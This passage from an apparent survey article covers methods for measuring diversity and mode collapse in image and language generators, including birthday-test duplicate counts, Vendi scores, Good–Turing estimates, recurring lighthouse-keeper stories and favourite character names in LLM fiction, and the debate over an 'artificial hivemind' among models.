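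A harder test would use a real collapse for which the correct answer is known. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that could be used for this. It contains problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a program that identifies which solution a language model has given. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each and was always right, but it gave only 1.16 different solutions per problem on average. In a set of Python problems with several hundred known solutions on average, 512 attempts at a problem produced between one and four different solutions. These gaps were found without an embedding, so a researcher could use them to check whether an embedding-based measure also finds them.

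### Finding the missing mode

A developer who sees a coverage score of 0.8 still has to find out which fifth of the data is missing. CADMA helps with this more than most measures because it sorts individual samples into four groups: real samples in undersupplied regions, generated samples in oversupplied regions, real samples that the generator doesn't reach, and generated samples outside every real neighbourhood. Examples from these groups showed that StyleGAN-XL, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, made too many red cars and too few ostrich-like birds, and failed to produce roosters and old-fashioned aircraft.

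People wrote these descriptions after looking at a few pictures, and the method does not count how many red cars there were or should have been. A subset scan does return a named group and its frequency, if the analyst has supplied the relevant features. A developer could combine the two by using CADMA to suggest "red cars" and then counting them in both sets of images.

Individual images in the undersupplied group also need careful interpretation, because there is often more than one way to form the largest number of pairs. In the example with groups A and B, A does have a shortage, but any of its three real samples could be the one with a partner. The algorithm's arbitrary choice of pairs determines which two appear to be missing.

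Like effective numbers and the FSD, these scores barely change when a small mode disappears. If a generator drops a kind of image that makes up 1% of the data, the correct score falls by 0.01, which is less than CADMA's average error of 0.027. Jiang, Chen and colleagues derive an even weaker response for a family of measures that includes their own. If a share ε of the outputs is faulty and the rest is perfect, the score is ε² times what it would be if every output were faulty, so a fault in 1% of outputs produces a ten-thousandth of the full score. They therefore recommend choosing important subgroups in advance and reporting the frequency of each one, including those that never appear. This requires a list of categories, which coverage measures were meant to make unnecessary.

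## Estimating diversity from repeated outputs when there is no reference

Coverage measures compare outputs with real data, which many users of a generator do not have. They can still learn about its diversity from the outputs alone, because a generator with few distinct outputs repeats itself sooner than one with many. Arora and Zhang (2017) used this to test GANs in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* The same arithmetic applies to any generator, although the GANs they tested are now obsolete.

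### The birthday test

In a group of 23 people, there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday. The number is surprisingly low because 23 people form 253 pairs, and each pair is a chance for a match. Arora and Zhang's test uses the same effect:

1. Generate a batch of images.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
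4. Repeat with new batches, and find the size at which about half of them contain a duplicate.

The program is needed because a batch of 400 images contains 79,800 pairs. A "duplicate" here means a near-duplicate, since these generators almost never produce exactly the same pixels twice.

Suppose a generator has N equally likely images. The second image differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. For a batch of M images, multiplying these probabilities gives

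chance of no duplicate ≈ exp(−M(M − 1)/2N)

because 1 − x is close to e⁻ˣ for small x, and the numbers from 1 to M − 1 add up to M(M − 1)/2. Setting the chance to one half gives N ≈ M(M − 1)/1.386. If half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate, N is therefore about 115,000. Arora and Zhang's rule of thumb, which squares the batch size, gives 160,000.

They also give a bound for uneven generators. If a share ρ of the output falls on N images, they put the chance of a duplicate among M samples at 1 − exp(−M²ρ/2N) or more. Duplicates are least likely when the N images are equally probable, so the proof uses that case. But ρ should be squared, since both members of a duplicate pair must come from those N images. The error makes little difference when ρ is close to 1, which is the case they go on to use.

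### What duplicates measure

Two independent outputs are the same with probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outputs. The inverse, 1/Σp², is an effective number of outputs that gives more weight to common ones. The birthday test estimates this number. A result of 115,000 means the generator repeats itself as often as one with 115,000 equally likely images would, though it may be able to produce many more.

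The difference can be enormous. Suppose one image makes up 10% of the output and a million others share the rest equally. A batch of 17 then has a better than even chance of containing the common image twice, so the test would give an estimate of about 200 images. The effective number based on squared probabilities is 100, while the version based on Shannon entropy is about 350,000. Arora and Zhang point out that such a concentration would be a fault, so the test correctly detects a problem here, but its estimate gives almost no information about the other 90% of the output.

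A GAN trained on bedrooms provides a real example. The most similar pairs were all corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 images. That pattern alone limits the effective number to about 440. With the corrupted images excluded, even the most similar pairs did not look alike.

### Faces, cars and frogs

Arora and Zhang tested GANs trained on CelebA, a set of roughly 200,000 portraits. DCGAN, a standard design at the time, produced a duplicate in at least half of batches of about 400, and in 90% of batches of 640. If all faces were equally likely, the first result would imply about 115,000 distinct faces and the second about 89,000, so the estimate is rough. Another design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to produce a duplicate at least half the time, which implies about 720,000 faces. The duplicates did not closely match any training portrait, so the generators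 lacked variety but had not simply memorised the data.

A GAN trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs gave results that varied widely by class. The last column applies the formula above to the published batch sizes.

| Class | Batch size for an even chance of a duplicate | Equally likely images |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 180,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 65,000 |
| Horse | 200 | 29,000 |
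| Cat, truck | 100 | 7,100 |
| Car, frog | 50 | 1,800 |

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 photographs of each class, so the generated cars and frogs repeated more often than random draws from those photographs would. If a pool contained equal numbers of generated images from all ten classes, about three quarters of the duplicate pairs would be cars or frogs. Duplicates can therefore show where a generator's output is concentrated, even without a reference.

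Earlier theory suggested that a GAN's generator could produce only a limited number of distinct images and still pass a small discriminator, the network trained to tell real images from generated ones. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with eight discriminator sizes. Diversity, measured as the square of the batch size, grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off. They describe this as a crude first test because they changed only the width of the discriminator's layers.

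The weakest part of the method is the judgement about what counts as a duplicate. Arora and Zhang could not apply the test to variational autoencoders, another older type of generator, because the faces were too blurry for anyone to tell whether two were the same. They argue that their estimates are upper limits, because a better similarity program could only find more duplicates. That is true for a fixed standard, but a looser standard would lower the estimates. CelebA's portraits show about 11,000 people, so a random batch of 400 real portraits would contain about seven pairs showing the same person. If such pairs counted as duplicates, the real data would seem to contain only about 11,000 faces. Arora and Zhang do not report running the test on real portraits, which would provide a null comparison.

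### Allowing for partial similarity

The Vendi score, the effective number based on pairwise similarities, doesn't require outputs to be sorted strictly into duplicates and distinct ones. For example, a sample might contain three pictures, A, B and C, where A and B have a similarity of s and C has a similarity of 0 to both. The table of similarities, divided by the sample size, 3, then has the eigenvalues (1 + s)/3, (1 − s)/3 and 1/3.

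| Similarity of A and B | Eigenvalues | Vendi score | Order-2 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.633, 0.333, 0.033 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

In the last row, A and B are identical, and the score is the same as for two kinds with shares of two thirds and one third.

The order-2 version, also called the RKE score, is the inverse of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for a whole distribution, in which the score is one divided by the average squared similarity of two independent outputs. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, that average is the probability that the two outputs are duplicates. The order-2 score therefore extends the quantity the birthday test is based on to outputs that only partly resemble each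 other.

Averaging the pairwise similarities is simpler but can miss repetition. *The Vendi Score* compared molecule generators, and average dissimilarity ranked a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of sequences, among the most diverse. The Vendi score ranked it last because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Most pairs came from different clusters, so the repetition hardly affected the average.

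*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* compared 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one of three ways: the number of kinds, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how far apart the kinds were. On Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score's ranking of the sets had an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct ranking. The best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88, and average distance did worse than both. No measure responded to only one of the three changes. A fall in the Vendi score therefore doesn't show whether the outputs include fewer kinds, are spread less evenly across them, or come from kinds that are more alike.

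### Vendi scores and sample size

Small samples make a generator look less diverse than it is, because they miss rare kinds. For r equally common kinds and n outputs, the Shannon entropy of the sample is too low by about (r − 1)/2n on average. With 1,000 kinds and 10,000 outputs, the effective number of kinds comes out at about 951 instead of 1,000. *The Vendi Score* reports 950.8 for a dataset with 1,000 possible combinations of three digits, so sampling alone could explain why the figure is below 1,000.

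Farnia and colleagues proved that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. How quickly the score levels off depends on the similarity function. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that the score for ImageNet photographs had almost levelled off at 5,000 images with cosine similarity. With a Gaussian similarity function, which falls off with distance at a rate the user sets, the score was still rising at 20,000. Larger samples are rarely practical, because doubling the sample makes the eigenvalue calculation take about eight times as long.

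They propose a truncated score that keeps only the largest t eigenvalues and divides the sum of the rest equally among them. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to t. The order-2 score does not need truncating because it settles quickly with any similarity function, but it is less sensitive to rare kinds. For one set of BigGAN images, Farnia and colleagues report a Vendi score of 886 and an order-2 score of 33. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends the infinite-order version, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, for detecting duplication and memorisation.

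The simplest precaution is to compare samples of equal size. Farnia and colleagues did this for several image collections and found that generated images had lower Vendi scores than real ones at every sample size. Generators trained on fewer images also scored lower, which supports the researchers' suggestion that models produce less variety because a finite training set contains less variety than the world.

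A high score is no guarantee of useful variety, since random noise also scores well.

### Similar pictures from unrelated prompts

Similar outputs from a single prompt may be harmless. For example, a request for the flag of Japan should give nearly the same picture every time. Similar pictures from unrelated prompts are harder to justify. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) called these default images and looked for them in Midjourney, a commercial image generator, in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*.

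The study began with 130 prompts that the generator was unlikely to recognise, such as invented names, misspelt words and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Among the 520 resulting images, it identified ten recurring pictures, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat. However, every prompt used the same seed, the number that fixes a generator's random choices. With different seeds, even a single prompt gave different default images that shared only some motifs, so using the same seed probably accounts for part of the resemblance.

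The researchers then searched images that users had made, usually with random seeds:

1. Collect 189,432 short prompts from Midjourney's public chat channels, with four images for each.
2. Group images whose embeddings are very close, keeping groups of at least three.
3. Discard groups in which any one word appears in half or more of the prompts.
4. Discard groups whose prompts have similar meanings, as measured by a text embedding.

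This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, or 4.8% of the total. Simonen and colleagues warn that this percentage does not estimate how common default images are on Midjourney, partly because they excluded prompts longer than 25 characters. None of the ten pictures from the first experiment appeared.

Some of the groups may be coincidences. Midjourney version 3 alone contributed 173,468 images, which form about 15 billion pairs, and at least half of the groups contain five images or fewer. Running the same search on captioned photographs would show how many groups to expect by chance. The largest groups, with up to 100 images, are stronger evidence, and the researchers found them stable across different settings in smaller trials.

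### Kinds that never appear

Repeated outputs give information about what the model produces often. If a kind of output never appears in n independent outputs, the sample gives only an upper limit on its frequency. A kind with true frequency p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and this value of p is the upper limit. With 1,000 outputs the limit is about 0.3%, so a kind that never appeared could still turn up about 3,000 times in a million outputs.

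This limit applies to a single kind that the researcher chose before looking at the sample. To have 95% confidence that the limits for 100 kinds all hold, the researcher must set each limit at about 7.6/n.

Good–Turing estimation gives the combined probability of all the kinds of output not yet seen. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma code, and I. J. Good first published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of outputs. Suppose a researcher sorts 1,000 generated jokes into kinds and finds 150 kinds that occur once. The chance that the next joke is of a new kind is then about 15%.

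A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n + 1 draws with probability (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing by n + 1 gives p(1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that the first n draws miss this kind and the next one produces it. Summing over all kinds gives the exact identity set out in *Forking* (2026): the expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1, equals the expected unseen probability after n draws. Estimating the unseen probability as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once in the first n draws, gives a value that is too high by at most 1/n on average.

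*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for individual samples that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(80)/n). This bound is 16 percentage points for 1,000 outputs and 1.6 points for 100,000. It holds for every possible distribution, so typical errors are smaller.

A related formula estimates the minimum number of unseen kinds. If f₁ kinds were seen once and f₂ were seen twice, the estimated minimum is f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)). With 150 jokes seen once and 50 seen twice, that is about 219 unseen jokes. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had missed.

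These estimates depend on how finely the researcher sorts the outputs. If every small change of wording counts as a new kind of joke, each kind occurs once and the estimated unseen probability is 100%. If all jokes about animals count as one kind, the estimate may be close to zero. The estimates also apply only to the sampling process that produced the outputs, a point Spangher and colleagues make about their own search and which also holds for language models. Many systems sample only from the most probable next tokens, so some texts can never appear however many outputs a researcher draws, though they could under a different setting.

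In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) extended Good–Turing estimation to predict how many new kinds of answer would appear in a much larger sample. They asked each of nine language models 1,000 times to name a possible use for language models, and counted answers with close embeddings as the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 696 kinds of answer and DeepSeek-V3 gave 17. They estimated that 100 times as many further requests would bring these totals to 3,013 and 48.

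Those totals are much less certain than the counts. Li and colleagues checked their method by hiding part of a sample, and its predictions were accurate for up to three times as many further outputs, far short of 100 times as many. The formula also limits the estimate. If no output in a sample repeats, it predicts about six to nine unseen kinds for each one seen under the settings they considered, whether the true number is ten thousand or a billion. Most of the models appeared to have shown about 23% of their kinds, which Li and colleagues interpret as a common tendency, but it may partly reflect this limit.

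### Outputs too rare to sample

Some outputs matter even if they occur only once in a million responses, such as dangerous instructions from a chatbot with many users. Ordinary sampling is very inefficient for measuring such rare outputs, because an event with probability p takes 1/p outputs on average to appear once. Adding up the model's probabilities for all such outputs is also impractical, because dangerous instructions can take too many forms to list.

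One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to break it into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of the attempts pass each of six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but each stage is common enough to measure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method. The model writes many texts in parallel, and the method repeatedly shifts effort towards beginnings that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. Weights correct for the shift, so if one beginning is copied ten times, each copy counts for a tenth of the original. The method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on several safety-related tasks.

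The hard part is choosing the promising beginnings. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the ideal guide would be the probability that each beginning eventually leads to the event. But before the first fragment, that probability is what the researcher wants to estimate, so Liu and colleagues use signals from the model's internal activity as a substitute.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied a simpler problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They estimated how often, over random inputs, a particular text fragment is a small model's top choice. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that make the fragment the top choice often found none and estimated zero. An alternative that recombined parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.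 Their own method, which works in stages, was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimated could score better, and a developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

### Why a missing kind has no name

All of these rare-event methods need a description of the event in advance, so they can measure a suspected gap but can't discover one. The other methods in this section don't need a description, but they can't identify what is missing. Suppose one generator draws only dogs and cats, and another draws only dogs and rabbits, with the same frequencies and the same degree of similarity between pictures. Both would produce the same number of duplicates, the same Vendi score and the same Good–Turing estimate, even though the first never draws rabbits and the second never draws cats.

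Comparing the outputs in a sample with each other can reveal repetition, but it can't show which kinds of output are missing. A generator leaves out endlessly many things, so we can identify the absence of rabbits, for example, as a gap only if a reference gives us reason to expect them.

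## Tracing the lighthouse keepers in stories written by language models

Short stories have no obvious reference distribution, since nobody can say what share of them should feature a lighthouse. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) therefore compares the words in generated stories with those in several substitutes: published novels, amateur fiction, web pages and the training data of one open model.

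### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

They used a small version of OLMo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data, and three commercial models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The five prompts were "Write a story" and close variants such as "Please tell a story". Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, which gave 20,000 stories and 12.8 million words. The researchers then looked for recurring elements:

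1. Another language model extracted the characters' first names, their professions and the settings from every story.
2. The researchers split these phrases into words. For each story they kept the name, profession and setting that were most common in the whole collection, and they discarded words that fewer than half of the models used. This left 663 words.
3. They ranked the words in each category and applied a changepoint analysis, which finds where a curve changes abruptly. Here the curve showed how many stories the top words covered, and the analysis separated a few very common words from the rest.

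The result was a core list of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the place "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The 88.3% is hard to interpret alone, because Hamilton and Mimno chose these words for being common in the generated stories. The 11 most common words of this kind in human stories might also appear in many of those stories, but Hamilton and Mimno do not report that comparison. They do report how often the same 11 words occur in 272,600 stories that people posted on a Reddit writing forum. Adding the counts for each word shows that at most 1.4% of those stories contain any of them, although the stories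 are about as long as the generated ones.

Lighthouses are spread more evenly across the four models' stories than the characters' names are. Nearly every Elias comes from Gemini, GPT or OLMo, and Gemini uses the name about 12 times as often per word as either of the other two. Mara appears mostly in GPT's stories and Elara mostly in OLMo's.

### Comparing word rates across collections

The table shows how often five of the core words occur per million words. The novels are 2,700 works published between 2007 and 2021. "Web fiction" is the text that a classifier labelled as fiction in OLMo's pre-training data, the large body of text from which the model first learned. Post-training is the later stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant.

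| Word | All generated stories | OLMo's stories | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| mayor | 198 | 272 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the novels, so the models are not simply using the name as often as contemporary novelists do. They are not matching amateur fiction either, since the rate in the Reddit stories is only 1.25.

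The low rate in web fiction shows that OLMo isn't simply reproducing its pre-training data. That rate is uncertain because the classifier mislabels some non-fiction as fiction. In a test with equal numbers of fiction and non-fiction passages, a quarter of those it labelled as fiction were non-fiction, and the error would probably be worse on web pages, where fiction is rarer. The true rate in web fiction could therefore be several times higher than 4.0, but it would have to be 600 times higher to match the generated stories.

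Post-training stories come closest to the generated stories, with 52.7 uses of "Elias" per million words, but the generated stories still use the name 46 times as often. The generated figure covers four models, while the training data belong to only one, OLMo. Compared with the post-training stories, OLMo's own stories use "Elias" 17 times as often, "Elara" 61 times as often and "lighthouse" 194 times as often.

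A rate per million words also depends on how often a word recurs within a story. Mara appears in fewer stories than Elias but has twice the rate, because stories with a Mara use the name about 20 times each, compared with about six for Elias. Among the novels, one book with a hero named Elias could supply hundreds of uses. Measuring the share of stories that contain a name avoids this problem. Elias appears in 26.5% of the generated stories and 0.02% of the stories on Reddit.

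### Into OLMo 3's training data

OLMo's post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. DPO, the preference training described earlier for image generators, raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the data for these stages and checked each for core words.

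| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

They give the total as 3,053, or just under 4% of the stories, which is slightly more than the sum of the three stages. Core words are densest in the later stages, although more than two thirds of the stories that contain them came from fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that a small amount of data had a disproportionate influence, and that models do not simply mimic the dominant patterns in their training data.

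That conclusion depends on whether the training stories answer requests similar to the test prompt. About three quarters of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and many of them are fan fiction about characters from cartoons, video games and Japanese media. A story requested about a particular cartoon character is unlikely to include Elias. A better comparison for "Write a story" would be the training stories that answer equally open requests. If these made up 2% of the stories, there would be about 1,600 of them, and all of them could contain core words, since 3,053 stories do. OLMo could then be reproducing its data quite faithfully. Seshadri and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they compared short image prompts with detailed captions, but Hamilton and Mimno do not report a breakdown by type of request.

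The DPO figure is also incomplete because the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each pair, while DPO learns from the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, the pairs would do little to make the model write about them more often. The odds ratio of a core word in preferred versus rejected answers would show whether the word is more common in the preferred ones.

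Much of the data also came from other language models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers for the version of OLMo that reasons before it responds, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. To the extent that the core stories came from such models, it remains to be explained where those models got their lighthouses.

The counts therefore show where core words occur in the data, but they don't show that these examples caused the habit. Repeating the post-training without the 3,053 stories would test that directly.

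Many post-training stories contain adult content or copyrighted characters. Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that alignment, the part of training meant to make a model safe and helpful, may steer it towards the least risky examples, such as a quiet tale about a lighthouse keeper. But even if the model disregarded nine tenths of its post-training stories and kept every one with a core word, those would make up only 39% of the remainder, so some other process would have to concentrate the output further.

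No one can repeat the trace for Claude, Gemini or GPT, because their training data are not public. The researchers think all current models probably used similar preference data, which would explain why lighthouses recur across their stories. But the models favour different names, which suggests that their data or training methods differ at least partly.

### More detailed requests

With 20,000 stories, the random sampling error is below one percentage point, but the five prompts are so similar that they are effectively one request. The result may be weak evidence about more specific requests, yet few people ask a chatbot for a story without saying what it should be about. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but give no figures.

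404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that a character of that name has turned up in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites. These sightings suggest that the pattern extends beyond the experiment to real use, but they don't show how common it is.

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) tested a much wider range of requests. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models write a prompt for each combination, so that no single wording would dominate. Sixteen models then wrote 1.1 million poems.

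Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words were common in only one family of models. For example, "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by the Gemma 3 models, depending on size, but in at most 2% of poems by any other model. Opening phrases also recurred, with nearly 17% of poems by the Ministral models beginning "in twilight's hush".

Yet the models used a long tail of rarer words. Each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can produce varied poems but seldom do. In the terms used earlier, this is mode collapse without much mode dropping. Some of the words in the tail are errors, such as "unwavsystem" for "unwav'ring", and the 248 topics must account for some of the variety. The tail shows which words a model can produce across many requests,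 but it doesn't show that repeating one request would eventually produce them.

The most common 1% of content words made up 46% to 62% of word occurrences in the models' poems, counting each word once per poem, compared with 25% in published human poems. But the human collection has only 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers a larger share of the text. Part of the gap would appear even if the models wrote exactly like the human poets. Drawing 1,442 poems at random from each model would remove this effect.

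Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Their main prompts required each story to include five given elements in a fixed order, shown as pictograms or listed in words. Even so, an average of 21% of a model's named characters had that model's most common name. In French, Leo was the most common name both in the stories and among babies born in 2020, but 16.6% of the characters had the name, compared with 0.7% of the babies.

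When the researchers left the five elements out of the prompt, the share of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71%. A bare prompt thus exaggerates the repetition, but much of it remains when users ask for something specific.

### Banning the favourite names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested what happens when a model may not use its favourites. They measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

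collision probability = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the number of named characters. The birthday test rests on the same idea, so the inverse is again an effective number. Under normal prompts the average collision probability was 7.3%, as if each model had about 14 equally common names.

The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. New favourites replaced the old ones. Gemma 3 switched from Tiber to Hemlock, Ministral 3 from Elias to Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 from Elara to Zog. Collisions among previously rare or absent names rose from about 0.2% to 1.4%. The researchers call this a balloon effect, because squeezing the distribution in one place makes it bulge in another.

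The new favourites were generally less dominant than the old ones. The total collision probability fell to about 1.6%, and the most common name's share fell from 21% to 8%. The ban removed more than three quarters of the concentration and shifted some of the rest to other names. It also made the names less natural, as the share of English characters whose names appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%.

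Llama 3.3, by contrast, became more repetitive. It had rarely named its characters, but after receiving the list of banned names it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times in about 200 stories, and its collision probability nearly tripled. A ban can thus change how a model responds to the whole request, rather than only removing some names and leaving the others in their old proportions. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect.

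Measuring success by counting the names Elias and Elara would have missed the rise of Zog and Zorvath. Researchers who draw up a word list before a change need to update it afterwards or use a measure that needs no list, such as collision probability.

A better approach was to have the model write each story with placeholders for names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. A program picked one set at random according to those probabilities. This reduced collisions by 89%, and adding a penalty for names that had already appeared many times raised the reduction to 95%. As with the poems, the model could produce variety but seldom did in response to ordinary requests.

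### Preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that training makes variety rare because of a typicality bias, meaning that people who rate answers favour familiar text even when it is no better. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers measured how predictable each answer was by the probabilities an untuned language model assigned to its text. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful.

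They represent the bias by adding a term to the reward for an answer:

reward = true quality + α ln p

Here p is the answer's probability under the model before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training normally balances reward against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Without bias, the best solution multiplies p by exp(quality/β). The extra term contributes another factor of exp(α ln p/β), which equals p to the power α/β, so the result is

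new probability ∝ p^γ × exp(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, only p^γ matters, so a mild preference can become a dominant one. Suppose a model sets 4% of its stories in a lighthouse and 1% in each of 96 other places. With γ = 3, the lighthouse gets a weight of 4³ = 64 and the other places together get 96, so the lighthouse's share rises to 40%. With γ = 4, it rises to 73%.

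The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with two language models, but they used the average log probability per text fragment, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. Their estimates therefore cannot be used directly in the formula for γ.

The theory also explains why stories converge on the same few elements better than it explains why lighthouses are among them. The effect it describes amplifies whatever was already most likely, and in OLMo's web fiction, mayors are more common than lighthouses. Lighthouses might still be the most likely setting when the prompt is just "Write a story", because a word's frequency across all fiction differs from its frequency in answers to one request. Language models wrote both answers in the preference pairs described above, so human taste could have influenced those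 pairs only indirectly, for instance through Qwen's training.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of OLMo 3's answers after each training stage, using the average distance between embeddings of 16 answers to the same prompt. Across 15 tasks, the reasoning version lost 62% of the original variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO. A version that answers directly lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and 23% in DPO. The reasoning version's fine-tuning examples came from just two other models, which may explain its larger early loss. But the effects of data and method are hard to separate, because the direct version began from the fine-tuned reasoning version.

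Supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce the variety of a model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tuned four models on human survey answers and on human solutions to programming problems. Some models began with less variety than the human answers and some with more, but with enough examples all of them moved towards the human level. By the same logic, a model tuned on the narrow output of two other models should become about as narrow as they are.

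On creative-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 after training. But a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all the variety, but its stories were preferred only about half of the time.

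These measurements don't show when the lighthouses appeared, because overall variety can fall at one training stage while a particular word becomes more common at another. OLMo's developers have published a version of the model from after each stage, so researchers could give every version the prompt "Write a story" and count the lighthouses. If lighthouses were already the most common setting before post-training, later stages could have amplified them as the typicality theory describes. If they first became common during fine-tuning, the examples written by other models would be the more likely source.

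## The dispute over how similar answers must be to count as collapse

Hamilton and Mimno could find repetition by counting the word "lighthouse". Most requests have no such marker, so researchers often compare whole answers by the similarity of their embeddings. They then have to decide how similar two answers must be to indicate collapse. Two teams disagree about this, though they examined some of the same data.

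### Evidence that models converge

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models repeat both themselves and one another. They extracted 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat and tested more than 70 models on a subset. Their main comparison between models covers 25 of those models, each of which answered every request in the subset 50 times.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average cosine similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. To compare models, the researchers pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. If each model's answers were unlike every other model's, all 50 would come from a single model.

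The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional map of the answers appeared to show just two main clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method designed to make output more varied. Even then, 81% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

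In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenge the map, the similarity threshold and the conclusion about training. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 mostly newer models and received the answers of 43 of the original models from Jiang and colleagues. They claim only that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, not that models are diverse.

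Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. In their paper, they concede that embeddings may miss some creative variation and that the contrast between rivers and weavers may be too simple.

### Two clusters on a flat map

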